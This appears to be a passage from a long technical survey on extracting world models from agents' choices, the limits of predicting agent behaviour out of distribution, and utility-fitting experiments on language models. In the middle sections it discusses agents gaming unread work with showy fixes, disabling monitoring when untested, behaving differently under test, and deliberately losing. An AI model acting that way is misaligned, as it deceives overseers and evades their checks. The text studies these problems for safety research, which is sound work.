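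If the door opens on 70 per cent of pushes, the chance that it opens at most 6 times in ten pushes is 0.35, and the chance of at most 7 is 0.62. A perfect robot therefore raises its right arm for every k up to 6 and its left arm from 7 onwards. We estimate the probability from the switch at 7 as 7/10, which is correct. A robot with δ = 0.5 may choose the worse alternative if it is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. This robot could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so our estimate would be between 0.6 and 0.8.

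Each push adds two steps to the goal, one for reaching the door and pushing it and one for what the door does. Raising an arm adds one more, so a goal with m pushes has depth n = 2m + 1. The theorem states that the estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For the proof, let X be the number of times the door opens in m pushes. X has mean mP and variance mP(1 − P).

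1. Suppose the robot switches at k, so it raises its right arm at k − 1 and its left arm at k. Each choice had at least 1 − δ times the other alternative's chance of success. It follows that $\Pr(X \le k)$ and $\Pr(X \ge k)$ are both at least $(1-\delta)/(2-\delta)$.
2. By a standard inequality of Chebyshev's, the chance that X is at least t standard deviations above its mean is at most $1/(1+t^2)$, and the same holds below the mean. If k is t standard deviations from the mean, then $1/(1+t^2) \ge (1-\delta)/(2-\delta)$, which simplifies to $t^2 \le 1/(1-\delta)$.
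3. So k is within $\sqrt{mP(1-P)/(1-\delta)}$ of mP. Dividing by m and writing m as (n − 1)/2 gives the bound.

With P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most √(0.5/45), or about 0.105. The actual error here is only 0.02. In 25 pushes, the door opens at most 11 times with probability 0.345 and at most 13 times with probability 0.655, so a robot with δ = 0.1 has to switch at 12 or 13, which gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52.

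Even an agent that does much worse than the best possible one must have an accurate model if it meets the condition for long enough goals. For P = 0.5, the bound falls to 0.05 at a depth of about 220 when δ = 0.1, and at a depth of about 2,000 when δ = 0.9. Rare events are harder to detect. If the door opens on 1 per cent of pushes, the chance that it stays shut for all 25 is 0.78. A perfect robot always bets on the smaller number of openings, so the estimate is 0. At this depth, a one-in-a-hundred event gives the same estimate as an impossible one.

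### Agents that look only one step ahead

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent needs no world model if all its goals concern the next state. Suppose the robot has two buttons that are equally likely to open the door. Pressing either one is optimal, whether they work 10 per cent of the time or 90 per cent. An agent of this kind only has to know which action is most likely to work. That action can be the same for any value of a given probability, so the agent's choices put no limit on that value.

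This fits the way the either-or questions work. They reveal a probability only because the robot has to weigh up repeated attempts.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tried the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most 5 different states. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of training. To extract the probabilities they used a simpler kind of question, which compares a run of successes with a run of failures. The average errors included these:

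| Maximum goal depth in the questions | 500 training steps | 2,000 training steps | 10,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

None of these agents met the theorem's condition. At every depth, they failed completely at some goals, so the worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The extraction still worked well when the agents did well on average.

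Increasing the depth from 50 to 600 made little difference, probably because most of the remaining error came from the agents themselves. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times. If each action had five equally likely results, estimating their probabilities by counting would leave an average error of about 0.03, close to the figure in the table.

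However, these agents were built around a world model. Each one learned the probabilities from its training data and planned with them. The experiment shows that the method can recover a world model from the choices of an agent that has one. It doesn't test the theorem's more surprising claim, that a competent agent built without a world model must have acquired one.

### Random choices and average performance

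The proof above requires an agent that always makes the same choice in the same situation. Language models usually sample their answers, and many training methods produce random policies. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to such agents if δ is below 1/2. At δ = 1/2 the method fails, because a robot that tosses a coin to decide which arm to raise always has at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing. The error bound is also weaker. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 25 pushes, it is about 0.19 instead of 0.105.

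Cifuentes also simplified the questions. "The door opens exactly 12 times in 25" covers about 5.2 million different sequences of results, and the original theorem treats each one as a separate alternative within the goal. For agents that don't choose at random, Cifuentes needs only goals with two alternatives, and the error falls faster with goal length than in the original theorem, in proportion to (log n)/n.

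Nayebi allows random choices and also replaces the worst-case condition with an average. This is a large gain for anyone who wants to measure the premise, since a single goal at which the agent always fails no longer ruins the guarantee. The argument treats each either-or question as a bet. Suppose the better alternative succeeds with probability 1/2 + m and the worse one with probability 1/2 − m, and the agent picks the worse one with probability w. Its chance of success is then 1/2 + m − 2mw. As a fraction of the best possible chance, the shortfall is

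$$\delta = w\cdot\frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

For example, if the better alternative succeeds 75 per cent of the time, m is 0.25 and the fraction is 2/3. An agent with a regret of 0.02 on this question picks the wrong side at most 3 per cent of the time.

When m is close to zero, the agent loses almost nothing by choosing wrongly, so its regret says little about its choice. Nayebi therefore picks a cut-off γ between 0 and 1/2 and ignores the agent's answers to questions with a smaller m. There can't be many of these, since they all lie close to the switching point. The result is a bound on the average error over all transitions:

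$$\text{average error} \le \frac{t}{\sqrt n} + \frac{\bar\delta}{c} + \text{a term of order } \frac1n, \qquad t=\sqrt{\frac{1+2\gamma}{1-2\gamma}},\quad c=\frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma}.$$

Here $\bar\delta$ is the average regret and n is the number of attempts, not the depth of the goal. With γ = 0.25, n = 400 and an average regret of 0.02, t is 1.73 and c is 2/3. The first two terms are 0.087 and 0.03, or about 0.117 in total. The remaining terms in the proof come to roughly 3.5/n, or 0.009. The tester can choose γ freely, and a value near 0.18 lowers the sum of the first two terms to about 0.11.

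Longer goals shrink the first term but not the second, because an agent with low average regret may be very wrong about a few transitions however long the goals are. Averaging over all transitions also makes a low error easy to achieve. In a world with 20 states, the probabilities of the 20 possible next states add up to 1, so they average 0.05. Guessing zero for all of them would give an average error of 0.05, well below 0.117.

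The same applies to regret. In a world with 100 states, an agent that always bet on the smaller number of successes would average only about 0.01 regret while knowing nothing about what its actions do. Low average regret is therefore good evidence of a world model only if the tester gives enough weight to events that actually happen. Nayebi's results for hidden information address this by requiring minimum shares of tests in which the event is likely and of tests in which it is unlikely.

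### What an agent has to remember

Nayebi's result about memory generalizes the case of the two couriers at a junction, only one of whom has heard on the radio that the bridge is closed.

The tester names a course of action, such as taking the bridge, and the agent bets on whether some later observation will follow, such as a sign for Memphis by evening. Suppose the correct probability of seeing the sign is 0.75 for the courier who heard nothing and 0.25 for the one who heard the news. If the agent's memory doesn't record the broadcast, it must bet the same way in both cases, and its regret averages at least 1/3 over the two, whatever mixture of bets it chooses.

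More generally, suppose that on a share q of tests, the agent's memory is the same for two histories that call for opposite bets, each with a margin of at least γ. Its average regret is then at least qc/2, where c depends on γ as before. At γ = 0.25, an agent with an average regret of 0.02 can confuse such histories on at most 6 per cent of tests. Nayebi also shows that if two agents have vanishingly small regret on the same tests, and neither remembers more than the tests require, their memories must match up to a relabelling.

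Nayebi proves that a tester cannot, in general, recover the agent's probabilities from these bets, even if the agent is perfect. Suppose a sensor is already set to show 0 forever with probability r and 1 forever otherwise. Whenever r is above one half, a perfect agent bets on every event that includes an endless run of zeros and against every other event, so it makes the same bets when r is 0.6 as when r is 0.9.

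The remedy resembles the von Neumann–Morgenstern method of measuring a traveller's utility for New York, but it measures a probability instead of a utility. The agent now chooses between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, which the tester varies. If the tester offers ten lotteries, with chances from 5 to 95 per cent, the share that the agent rejects in favour of betting on the event estimates the event's probability. With K lotteries, the average squared error is at most $2\bar\delta + 1/(4K^2)$.

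For ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.02, this is 0.0425, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.21. Guaranteeing a typical error of 0.05 with twenty lotteries would require an average regret below about 0.001. Probabilities recovered this way are therefore rough unless the agent is almost perfect.

In this version, the agent only announces a bet while the environment carries out the prescribed actions. The premise is that the agent is good at forecasting, so the conclusion that it must be able to make forecasts is unsurprising. The memory theorem is more informative because it identifies a specific loss in performance for each distinction the agent fails to keep.

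### Narrower and stranger versions

Cifuentes handles hidden information differently and keeps the original questions about the true state of the world. The theorem still holds, even for a robot that can see nothing. The goals refer to what the door really does, so the robot can achieve one without knowing that it has. There is also no deadline, so a robot that wanders at random will eventually push the door often enough. Its only real decision is which arm to raise at the start, and to get that right, it has to know how often the door opens.

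Cifuentes acknowledges that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false. The robot also wouldn't need to know the hidden world if the goals concerned only what it could observe. We can therefore conclude less from the result about ordinary agents with poor sensors than the paper's title suggests.

Real systems are good at some tasks and bad at others, so a theorem that requires competence at every goal of a given depth fits them poorly. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent that can carry out certain instructions in ordinary language must have a partial world model, which covers the actions that can achieve what the agent intends. For example, closing a robot hand can pick up a block only if the hand is next to it. In tabletop robot tasks, planning with partial models earned higher rewards than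 planning with full ones because it had fewer options to search. But in a block-stacking test with a perfect simulator, mistakes about which actions were possible made planning fail badly when search was limited.

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) uses a different measure. Mutual information is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, so researchers can use it to describe a link between an agent and its world without reconstructing each probability.

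### How many questions a tester would need

Richens and Everitt's method assumes that the tester can ask as many questions as necessary and see the agent's exact choice probabilities, but a real system returns only one sampled action per question. In September 2026, Levine posed an open problem, MAIS-02, about how many experiments a tester would then need. It concerns a finite decision problem with two-valued variables and a known utility function, and an agent whose regret is at most δ across the family of changes. Levine asks how many experiments determine the causal structure and its probabilities to within a stated error, and how that number depends on δ. Levine suggests starting with problems that have only two variables, where one can compute exactly which models fit the observed behaviour.

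In the treatment example, if the tester knows only that the agent switches somewhere between α = 0.35 and α = 0.45, treatment A could be 1.2 to 1.9 times as effective on its patients as treatment B is on B's patients. Errors like this would carry over into every later equation that used the result.

Nayebi's estimate for fully visible worlds works better because it adds up the answers to all the questions about a transition instead of looking for a single switching point. With 400 attempts, k has 401 possible values, so there are 401 questions per transition. If the tester asks each question once and the answers are independent, sampling adds a standard error of at most about 0.025. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, so the whole model would take about 800,000 questions. With 1,000 states and the same 5 actions, it would take about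 2 billion. The method is practical for a small simulated world, but not for an agent working on the open internet, where nobody has a list of states.

The tester also has to measure regret, which depends on the best possible success rate, and that rate depends on the probabilities the tester wants to learn. The tester can still put an upper limit on regret, because no agent can succeed more than 100 per cent of the time, so one that achieves a goal 80 per cent of the time has a regret of at most 0.2. But a tester who measures the success rate by watching the robot push the door could learn the probability directly by counting how often the door opens. Extraction saves work only if the tester has other reasons to trust the agent on these questions, such as its results on similar tasks.

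### A model in the policy, but perhaps not in the mind

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that an agent can behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without building an internal model of the world. Richens and colleagues conclude from their theorem that a general agent must have one. An obvious objection is that the theorem recovers a model from the agent's behaviour and does not show what is inside the agent.

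A robot could choose which arm to raise by looking up the answer in a huge table that covers every possible question about the door. This robot contains a world model in the theorem's sense, because a short calculation turns the table's entries into probabilities. But the robot need not contain anything that corresponds to the door, or use those probabilities to plan. Richens and colleagues accept this limit, claiming that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it. Levine makes the same point about Richens and Everitt's theorem.

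The result is still useful despite this objection. A policy is computed from the network's weights and activations, so the information must be somewhere in them for researchers to find. A table with an entry for every goal would also be far too large for any practical agent, so a more compact form is likely, though no theorem here proves that. Brooks could still be right that a capable agent needs no separate component that works as a model, but the agent can't do without the information.

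Although good answers to the either-or questions show that the agent has the information, bad answers don't show that it lacks it. An agent might know how the door behaves but plan badly, or it might answer wrongly on purpose. Richens and colleagues note that examining a network's inner activity can succeed in some cases where their method fails.

Even a perfectly extracted world model leaves out some facts about cause and effect. Suppose a robot can press either of two buttons, and a light comes on half the time whichever it presses. In one possible world, the light would have done the same thing if the robot had pressed the other button, while in a second it would have done the opposite. The probability that the light comes on after each press is the same in both worlds, so Nayebi concludes that competence at these goals can't reveal which one the agent thinks it is in. Asking whether an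 action caused harm raises the same kind of question about what would have happened otherwise.

### The goal comes from the tester

These theorems all infer what an agent knows about the world and take its goal as given. In Richens and Everitt's theorem, the experimenter already knows the utility function. In the later ones, the tester gives the agent a goal and assumes that it pursues it competently. Richens and colleagues describe their work as the third side of a triangle. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model, and their method derives a world model from a policy and a goal. Inferring the goal and the beliefs together requires further assumptions, because many combinations of goals and beliefs fit the same behaviour.

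Richens and colleagues offer a version for agents with false beliefs. It assumes that the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model of the world, and asking the same questions then recovers that model, even if it is wrong. This could help explain accidents such as Levine's example of a delivery drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map marks a highway as the destination. But the assumption can't be measured in the same way, since success in the world doesn't show whether an agent is acting well according to its own model. This version also assumes from the start that the agent has a model.

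These theorems don't distinguish a safe agent from a dangerous one with the same abilities. A drone that carries a pizza and a drone that carries a bomb need the same information about wind, batteries and streets. If both reliably fly wherever a tester sends them, the tester will recover the same map from each by asking the either-or questions.

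## What behaviour in tests can and cannot say about behaviour elsewhere

Before releasing an AI agent, a developer needs to know what it will do in situations that no test covered. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much of this an observer can predict from recorded behaviour. Even under generous assumptions about the agent, in many cases the observer can't rule out any action.

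### What the observer may assume

The agent picks a decision, and a score Y between 0 and 1 measures the result. Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent picks the decision with the highest expected Y according to a causal model, which describes how each variable depends on the others and on hidden factors. Nothing inside the agent has to resemble this model. They also assume that the observer knows Y, for instance because it is the training reward, and that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its model gives the correct probabilities for what follows each decision in the training environment.

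The observer needs data on every decision, including bad ones. An agent that took only the safe option in training would leave no record of what the other options lead to.

Then somebody changes the environment by fixing a variable Z at a value z, and the agent knows this. Bellot and colleagues call the agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, whichever grounded model the agent has, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. Weak predictability is enough for safety if the ruled-out decision is the dangerous one.

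### The medical assistant

In the paper's main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments. There are five equally common kinds of patient, which nobody can tell apart in advance.

| Kind of patient | Blood pressure in target range | Recovers with treatment 0 | Recovers with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | no | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes |
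| 5 | no | no | no |

Treatment 1 cures three of the five kinds of patient and treatment 0 cures two, so a competent assistant prescribes treatment 1. If every patient also takes a drug that brings blood pressure into the target range, nothing changes for kinds 1 and 4. Nobody has seen how the other three kinds respond to either treatment with their blood pressure in range, so treatment 1 could cure from two to five kinds, and treatment 0 from one to four.

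The assistant might therefore believe that treatment 1 is worse by up to 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, or that treatment 0 is worse by up to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Bellot and colleagues give two complete models that both match all the training data. In one, treatment 1 now cures 80 per cent of patients and treatment 0 cures 20 per cent. In the other, treatment 1 cures 40 per cent and treatment 0 cures 80 per cent. The observer can't tell which model the assistant has, and so can't predict which treatment it will prescribe.

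### The general bound

For each decision d, let $a_d$ be the probability, in training under that decision, that Z had the value z and the agent was in context c, meaning the information it sees before deciding. Let $b_d$ be the probability that Z had some other value, and $m_d$ the average score in the cases that $a_d$ covers. The observer can rule out a decision d* in context c exactly when some other decision d satisfies

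$$\frac{m_d\,a_d}{a_d+b_d}\;>\;\frac{m_{d^*}\,a_{d^*}+b_{d^*}}{a_{d^*}+b_{d^*}}.$$

The first fraction is the lowest value the agent could assign to d, reached when it expects all the unseen cases to go badly. The second is the highest value it could assign to d*. If the inequality fails for every d, two models fit all the data but d* is the better choice under only one of them, so no further analysis of the same data can settle whether it is better.

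The condition is easier to read when the decision affects neither Z nor the context, so that a and b are the same for every decision. Let x be the amount by which d outscored d* in the cases where c and z occurred, and let

$$q=\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

The condition then becomes $qx-(1-q)>0$. With no context, q is simply the share of training cases in which Z already had the value z.

A corollary covers agents that maximize only approximately. Suppose the agent reliably avoids d* only when another decision looks better by more than λ. The condition $qx-(1-q)>0$ then becomes $qx-(1-q)>λ$, so the observer can rule out d* when q exceeds (1 + λ)/(1 + x).

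| Advantage of d over d* in the recorded cases (x) | q must exceed, for an exact maximizer | q must exceed, with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | impossible |

The bound is useful when something that was already common in training becomes universal in the new environment. When q is one half or less, the bound allows every decision, however bad some of them looked. Rare contexts lower q. If Z had the value z in 90 per cent of cases, but only a tenth of those cases occurred in the relevant context, q is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.1), or about 0.47, and the observer cannot rule out any decision. For an event that never occurred in training, such as the agent's first chance to disable its monitoring, q is 0.

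Vaguer changes make behaviour even harder to predict. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns only that the mechanism behind Z has changed, but not how, no training data can rule out any decision. Data from the new environment help a little. Suppose the assistant moves to an older population in which 90 per cent of patients have the blood pressure reading that 40 per cent had in training. For patients with that reading, the assistant might believe that treatment 1 is worse by up to 0.56. The limit for treatment 0 is 1, which rules nothing out. This last bound isn't tight, so the assistant may be more predictable than it implies.

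Relaxing the other assumptions also widens the range. Bellot and colleagues estimate by random sampling that the limits in the drug example rise from 0.4 and 0.8 to 0.55 and 0.88 if the assistant's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1. Sampling can miss the worst case, and direct calculation gives 0.6 and 0.9. They also consider an assistant that has learned a notion of recovery that differs from the intended one. If at least 90 per cent of patients who recover by the official measure also recover by the assistant's measure, the limits are 0.64 and 0.82. With no assumption linking the two measures, both limits are 1.

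### Two agents that make the same choices

The last case is the most worrying, because the observer usually doesn't know the agent's goal. Choices alone can't reveal both the agent's goal and its beliefs.

A coding agent chooses between a thorough fix and a showy one, and a reviewer may or may not read the result. The agent values the thorough fix at 6 in either case. It values the showy fix at 8 if the reviewer reads it and at 1 otherwise. Consider two possible agents:

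- Agent A believes that the reviewer reads 90 per cent of its work, and it cares equally about work that is read and work that isn't.
- Agent B believes that the reviewer reads half of its work, and it cares nine times as much about work that is read.

For agent A, the thorough fix is worth 6 and the showy one is worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 1 = 7.3. For agent B, the figures are 30 and 36.5. Both choose the showy fix, and they will agree on every other choice of this kind because B's totals are always five times A's. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) explains that, in general, one can replace an agent's beliefs with almost any others and keep its choices the same by rescaling its utilities in each circumstance.

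Both agents then move to a new site, where they learn that a coin toss decides whether anyone reads the work. Agent A now values the showy fix at 4.5, so it switches to the thorough one. Agent B already believed the chance was one half, so it carries on as before.

*Belief identification by proxy* (2023) rightly notes that this ambiguity is harmless if one only wants to predict more choices of the same kind. Either description of the coding agent predicts its choices at the old site, but a developer deciding whether to move it to the new site needs to know which one is true.

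Grounding would distinguish the two agents. If the reviewer read 90 per cent of the work and the agent knew it, the agent could not hold agent B's belief. But grounding is an assumption about the agent's beliefs, and these choices can't confirm it.

### Goals and planning methods

An agent may also be bad at pursuing its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a goal plus a planner, which is whatever turns the goal into behaviour. Any goal fits any behaviour, because one can always posit a planner that turns that goal into that behaviour. They wrote about inferring what people want, but the argument also applies to machines.

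A chess program that tries to win and plans well plays exactly the same games as one that tries to lose but always picks the move its planning rates worst for losing, so no number of test positions can distinguish them. If a developer then upgrades the planner to one that works properly, the first program will still try to win, but the second will start losing on purpose.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the goal and the planner.

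1. Running a planner on its goal produces the agent's policy. A program for any pair that fits the behaviour therefore becomes a program for the policy with a few extra lines.
2. Given the policy, a few more lines produce a degenerate pair. The goal is the one from Shah's construction, which awards 1 point for doing whatever the policy does, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate score.
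3. The degenerate pair is therefore almost as short as the shortest pair that fits.

Describing the reversed chess player takes only two more minus signs than describing the ordinary one. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair a sensible person would choose is much longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to encode a great deal about human biases. This second claim is a conjecture, and it seems weaker for AI systems, whose planning may be less idiosyncratic. The result about reversed pairs doesn't depend on this conjecture.

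### Adding assumptions

In practice, researchers assume a planner and then look for the goal. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that the agent chooses better actions more often, with some randomness, and uses simplicity to select among the rewards that remain. It reports more interpretable and transferable rewards in several gridworlds. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the planner was already assumed and simplicity was needed only to select the reward.

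*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning how behaviour relates to goals from tasks where the goals are known, partly because inferring goals is unreliable when the assumptions about how the agent plans are wrong. Such tasks are hard to find for trained AI agents, since the training reward may not be the agent's goal.

Economists face the same problem when they infer people's goals and beliefs from their choices. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) give a formula by which, in a world with 20 states and 5 actions, a policy has 80 free numbers, while the goals, beliefs and patience behind it have 2,081. Economists often reduce the number of unknowns by assuming that people's beliefs are correct, much as Bellot and colleagues assume grounding. They can also assume the goal and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional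 tennis players that assumes a server wants to win the game and infers what the server believes about where to aim.

Even if a system's beliefs and planner are fixed, several goals can fit its behaviour. A traveller who leaves Chicago for Memphis may like Memphis or dislike Chicago. If the only road out of Chicago now leads to New York, the traveller who dislikes Chicago will still leave, but the one who likes Memphis has no reason to. Rawat and Rust report, however, that some predictions about new conditions are the same for every goal that fits the data. A safety team could check whether the prediction it needs is one of these before trying to recover the whole goal.

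### Varying the environment

If the traveller's two possible goals lead to different choices on a new road, a tester can build that road and see which choice the traveller makes. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that an agent's behaviour in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics determines its rewards up to a constant, given the usual assumptions about how it plans.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that a single environment can leave the reward ambiguous even with unlimited feedback. For example, feedback in a test world without lava cannot show how much the agent should avoid lava. They generated 50 small worlds, held back 10, and wrote an algorithm that picks the most informative of the rest for teaching a reward to a learner. The learner had zero regret on the held-out worlds in one domain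 and close to zero in a second, while spreading the same number of queries at random left clear regret in both. When teaching by demonstration, the algorithm needed only four to six worlds on average.

This is encouraging, but the teacher knew the true reward, which was a weighted sum of known features, and gave flawless feedback. The held-out worlds also came from the same generator as the rest. A tester facing an unfamiliar agent has none of these advantages, but could borrow the idea of choosing test environments by which goals they would tell apart.

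Bellot and colleagues have a matching result for agents grounded in several environments. Suppose a change fixes two independent variables at values that each occurred in 60 per cent of training cases. The combination occurred in 36 per cent, so the observer cannot rule out any decision. If the agent has also trained in an environment where the first variable was fixed at that value, the combination occurred in 60 per cent of cases there, and the observer can rule out any decision that scored more than 0.67 below another.

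Testing in more environments can't expose the reversed chess player, who plays the same moves in all of them. It also helps less if the agent can tell it is being tested, because being tested is then one of the conditions that will change.

### Looking inside the model

Measuring an agent's beliefs without relying on its choices would let us separate those beliefs from its utilities. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) shows that, in the kind of trade-off the coding agents illustrate, fixing the beliefs also fixes the relative utilities, and vice versa.

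Levine gives another reason to examine a network's internals. Two networks with equally low training error can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, depending on which algorithm each one learned. Researchers can search for such differences with a probe, a simple test that predicts some feature from the network's internal activations. A probe may pick up only a correlation, so they also need to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. In Levine's example, from several public chat models, a single direction in the activations predicts whether the model will refuse a request, and adding or subtracting it turns refusal on or off.

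A switch for refusal is still far from a utility function. Richens and colleagues also point out that researchers partly train probes on the answers they are looking for, so what looks like a world model in the agent may be in the probe, or in the two together.

### What a coherence theorem would have to add

The medical assistant is perfectly coherent, in that it maximizes expected utility exactly. Its beliefs about the training environment are true and the observer knows its utility function, but the observer still cannot predict its next prescription. A theorem showing only that advanced agents maximize expected utility would therefore remove none of these limits.

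To do better, the theorem would need a premise about what carries over to the new situation. Bellot and colleagues show that such premises work: assuming even a little about the causal structure behind blood pressure and recovery tightens the bounds. It would also need evidence about the goal or the beliefs that doesn't come from choices alone, and it would have to tolerate error in all of this. Their corollaries suggest what the result might look like. With no context, and with beliefs that may be off by δ, the observer can rule out d* if

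$$qx-(1-q)-2\delta>\lambda.$$

With q = 0.95, x = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the left side is 0.325, so the forecast holds for any agent with λ below 0.325. If q is 0.7 instead, the left side is −0.05 and the forecast fails.

For an agent that has never had the chance to disable its monitoring, q is 0, and ordinary testing won't raise it. A tester could still apply the results of monitored runs to unmonitored ones if the agent believed its actions had the same consequences in both and valued those consequences the same way. Monitored runs can't establish either condition, so the evidence would have to come from the agent's internals or from a theory of what training produces. Levine lists a theory that predicts an agent's effective goals from its training as an important advance that researchers have yet to make.

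## Experiments on the preferences of language models

Researchers can test whether a language model's preferences satisfy the axioms by giving it thousands of choices. Theorems such as Afriat's suit this work because they state everything that a given kind of rationality implies for a finite list of answers (Andrews, *Revealed Rationality*, 2026). If a model passes, no further test of the same answers can find it irrational in that sense. Nobody has to supply correct answers. In an early example that Andrews cites, Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 divide budgets between two goods. The model's average efficiency index was above 0.997, higher than people score in comparable experiments. But two goods and few budgets give a model little opportunity to be inconsistent, and later experiments asked about much more.

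### Utility Engineering

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed pairs of these to 23 chat models, 18 open and 5 proprietary, and told each model to name the one it preferred by answering only "A" or "B". Because there are 124,750 possible pairs, they used an algorithm to choose the most informative ones. They usually asked each question ten times and presented the options in both orders.

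They then fitted a random-utility model, in which the utility of each outcome x varies from one question to the next around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The predicted probability of choosing x over y is Φ(t), where t is μ(x) − μ(y) divided by the square root of the sum of the two variances. Φ(t) is the chance that a standard bell curve gives a value below t. If the kayak has a mean of 1, a pet parrot has a mean of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the predicted probability of choosing the kayak is 84 per cent.

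Larger models were more decisive and had fewer preference cycles. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25 per cent that coin flips would produce. The fitted utilities also predicted held-back choices more accurately for larger models. In more capable models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. This held even when a model had to judge the probabilities itself, as when the outcome depended on who would win a future election.

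Another test resembled the backward calculation in Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, but included probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios in which two starting states could each lead to either of two endings, and checked whether the utilities of the starting states followed from the value and probability of the endings. The fit improved with scale, but became much worse when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. They also asked open questions, such as which painting in a museum a model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

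Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have emerged in language models in a meaningful sense, and that developers should inspect and change them directly. In a first attempt, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. The model's agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent.

Some of the values they found were alarming. GPT-4o appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but that figure depends heavily on the formula used to calculate it. The researchers modelled the utility of saving *N* people from a country as *a* ln *N* + *b*. If *a* is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is the exponential of the difference in *b* divided by *a*. A model whose choices hardly depend on the number of people has a small *a*, so a slight preference between countries becomes a large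 exchange rate. With *a* = 0.1, a difference of 0.23 in *b* gives a rate of about ten to one. If the utility of each outcome had a variance of 0.5, such a model would choose the favoured country only 59 per cent of the time when the numbers were equal.

### What a good fit establishes

A model can have a low rate of cycles even if it ranks outcomes only coarsely. Suppose a model can only sort outcomes into five equally common grades, and flips a coin between outcomes of the same grade. A cycle requires three outcomes of the same grade, which happens in 1 of 25 triples, and the coin flips then produce a cycle a quarter of the time. This model would have cycles in only 1 per cent of triples. The result for the largest models therefore shows that they rank very different outcomes at least roughly, but not that their ranking is fine enough to decide between outcomes of similar value.

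Critics also pointed out that the order of the options affected the answers. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often answered "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the models' way of expressing indifference when forced to choose. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into an even split, and it made the utilities fit much better.

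But an agent with a preferential gap also has to give an answer, and this random-utility model can fit its answers well because it allows some outcomes' utilities to vary more than others. A good fit is therefore no evidence that preferences are complete. Consider again the agent that chooses the Fabergé egg with a dollar over the plain egg 99 times in 100, but splits evenly between the wedding album and either egg. Suppose the two eggs' utilities have means of 1 and 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, while the album's has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 20. The model then predicts that the agent will choose the egg with a dollar over the plain egg 99 per cent of the time, the egg with a dollar over the album 51 per cent of the time, and the plain egg over the album 49 per cent of the time, which almost exactly matches its actual choices.

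Improving the album as well would reveal the gap. If the agent takes the album with a dollar over the plain album 99 times in 100, but still splits evenly between any egg and any album, no means and variances can fit all its choices. An experiment designed to find gaps would therefore have to improve both options. A simpler approach is to let models decline to choose. *Mind the Gap* (2026) added the answers "equal" and "depends" to a set of moral dilemmas and counted those answers separately instead of forcing them into a ranking.

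### Improving one option step by step

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices proves little, and that real values should extend to new cases. They took 100 statements from *Utility Engineering* and used a language model to write six variants of each, three less attractive and three more. They discarded any set whose order was unclear to a second model. Then they compared all seven versions of each remaining statement with 30 fixed statements, asking each question 20 times.

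A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B. So as one statement improves, the model's rate of choosing it should never fall. Rates of 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75 and 90 per cent pass this test, but the sequence would fail if the fifth rate were 48. The share of sequences that passed depended strongly on whether the model could reason in writing before it answered.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
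|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
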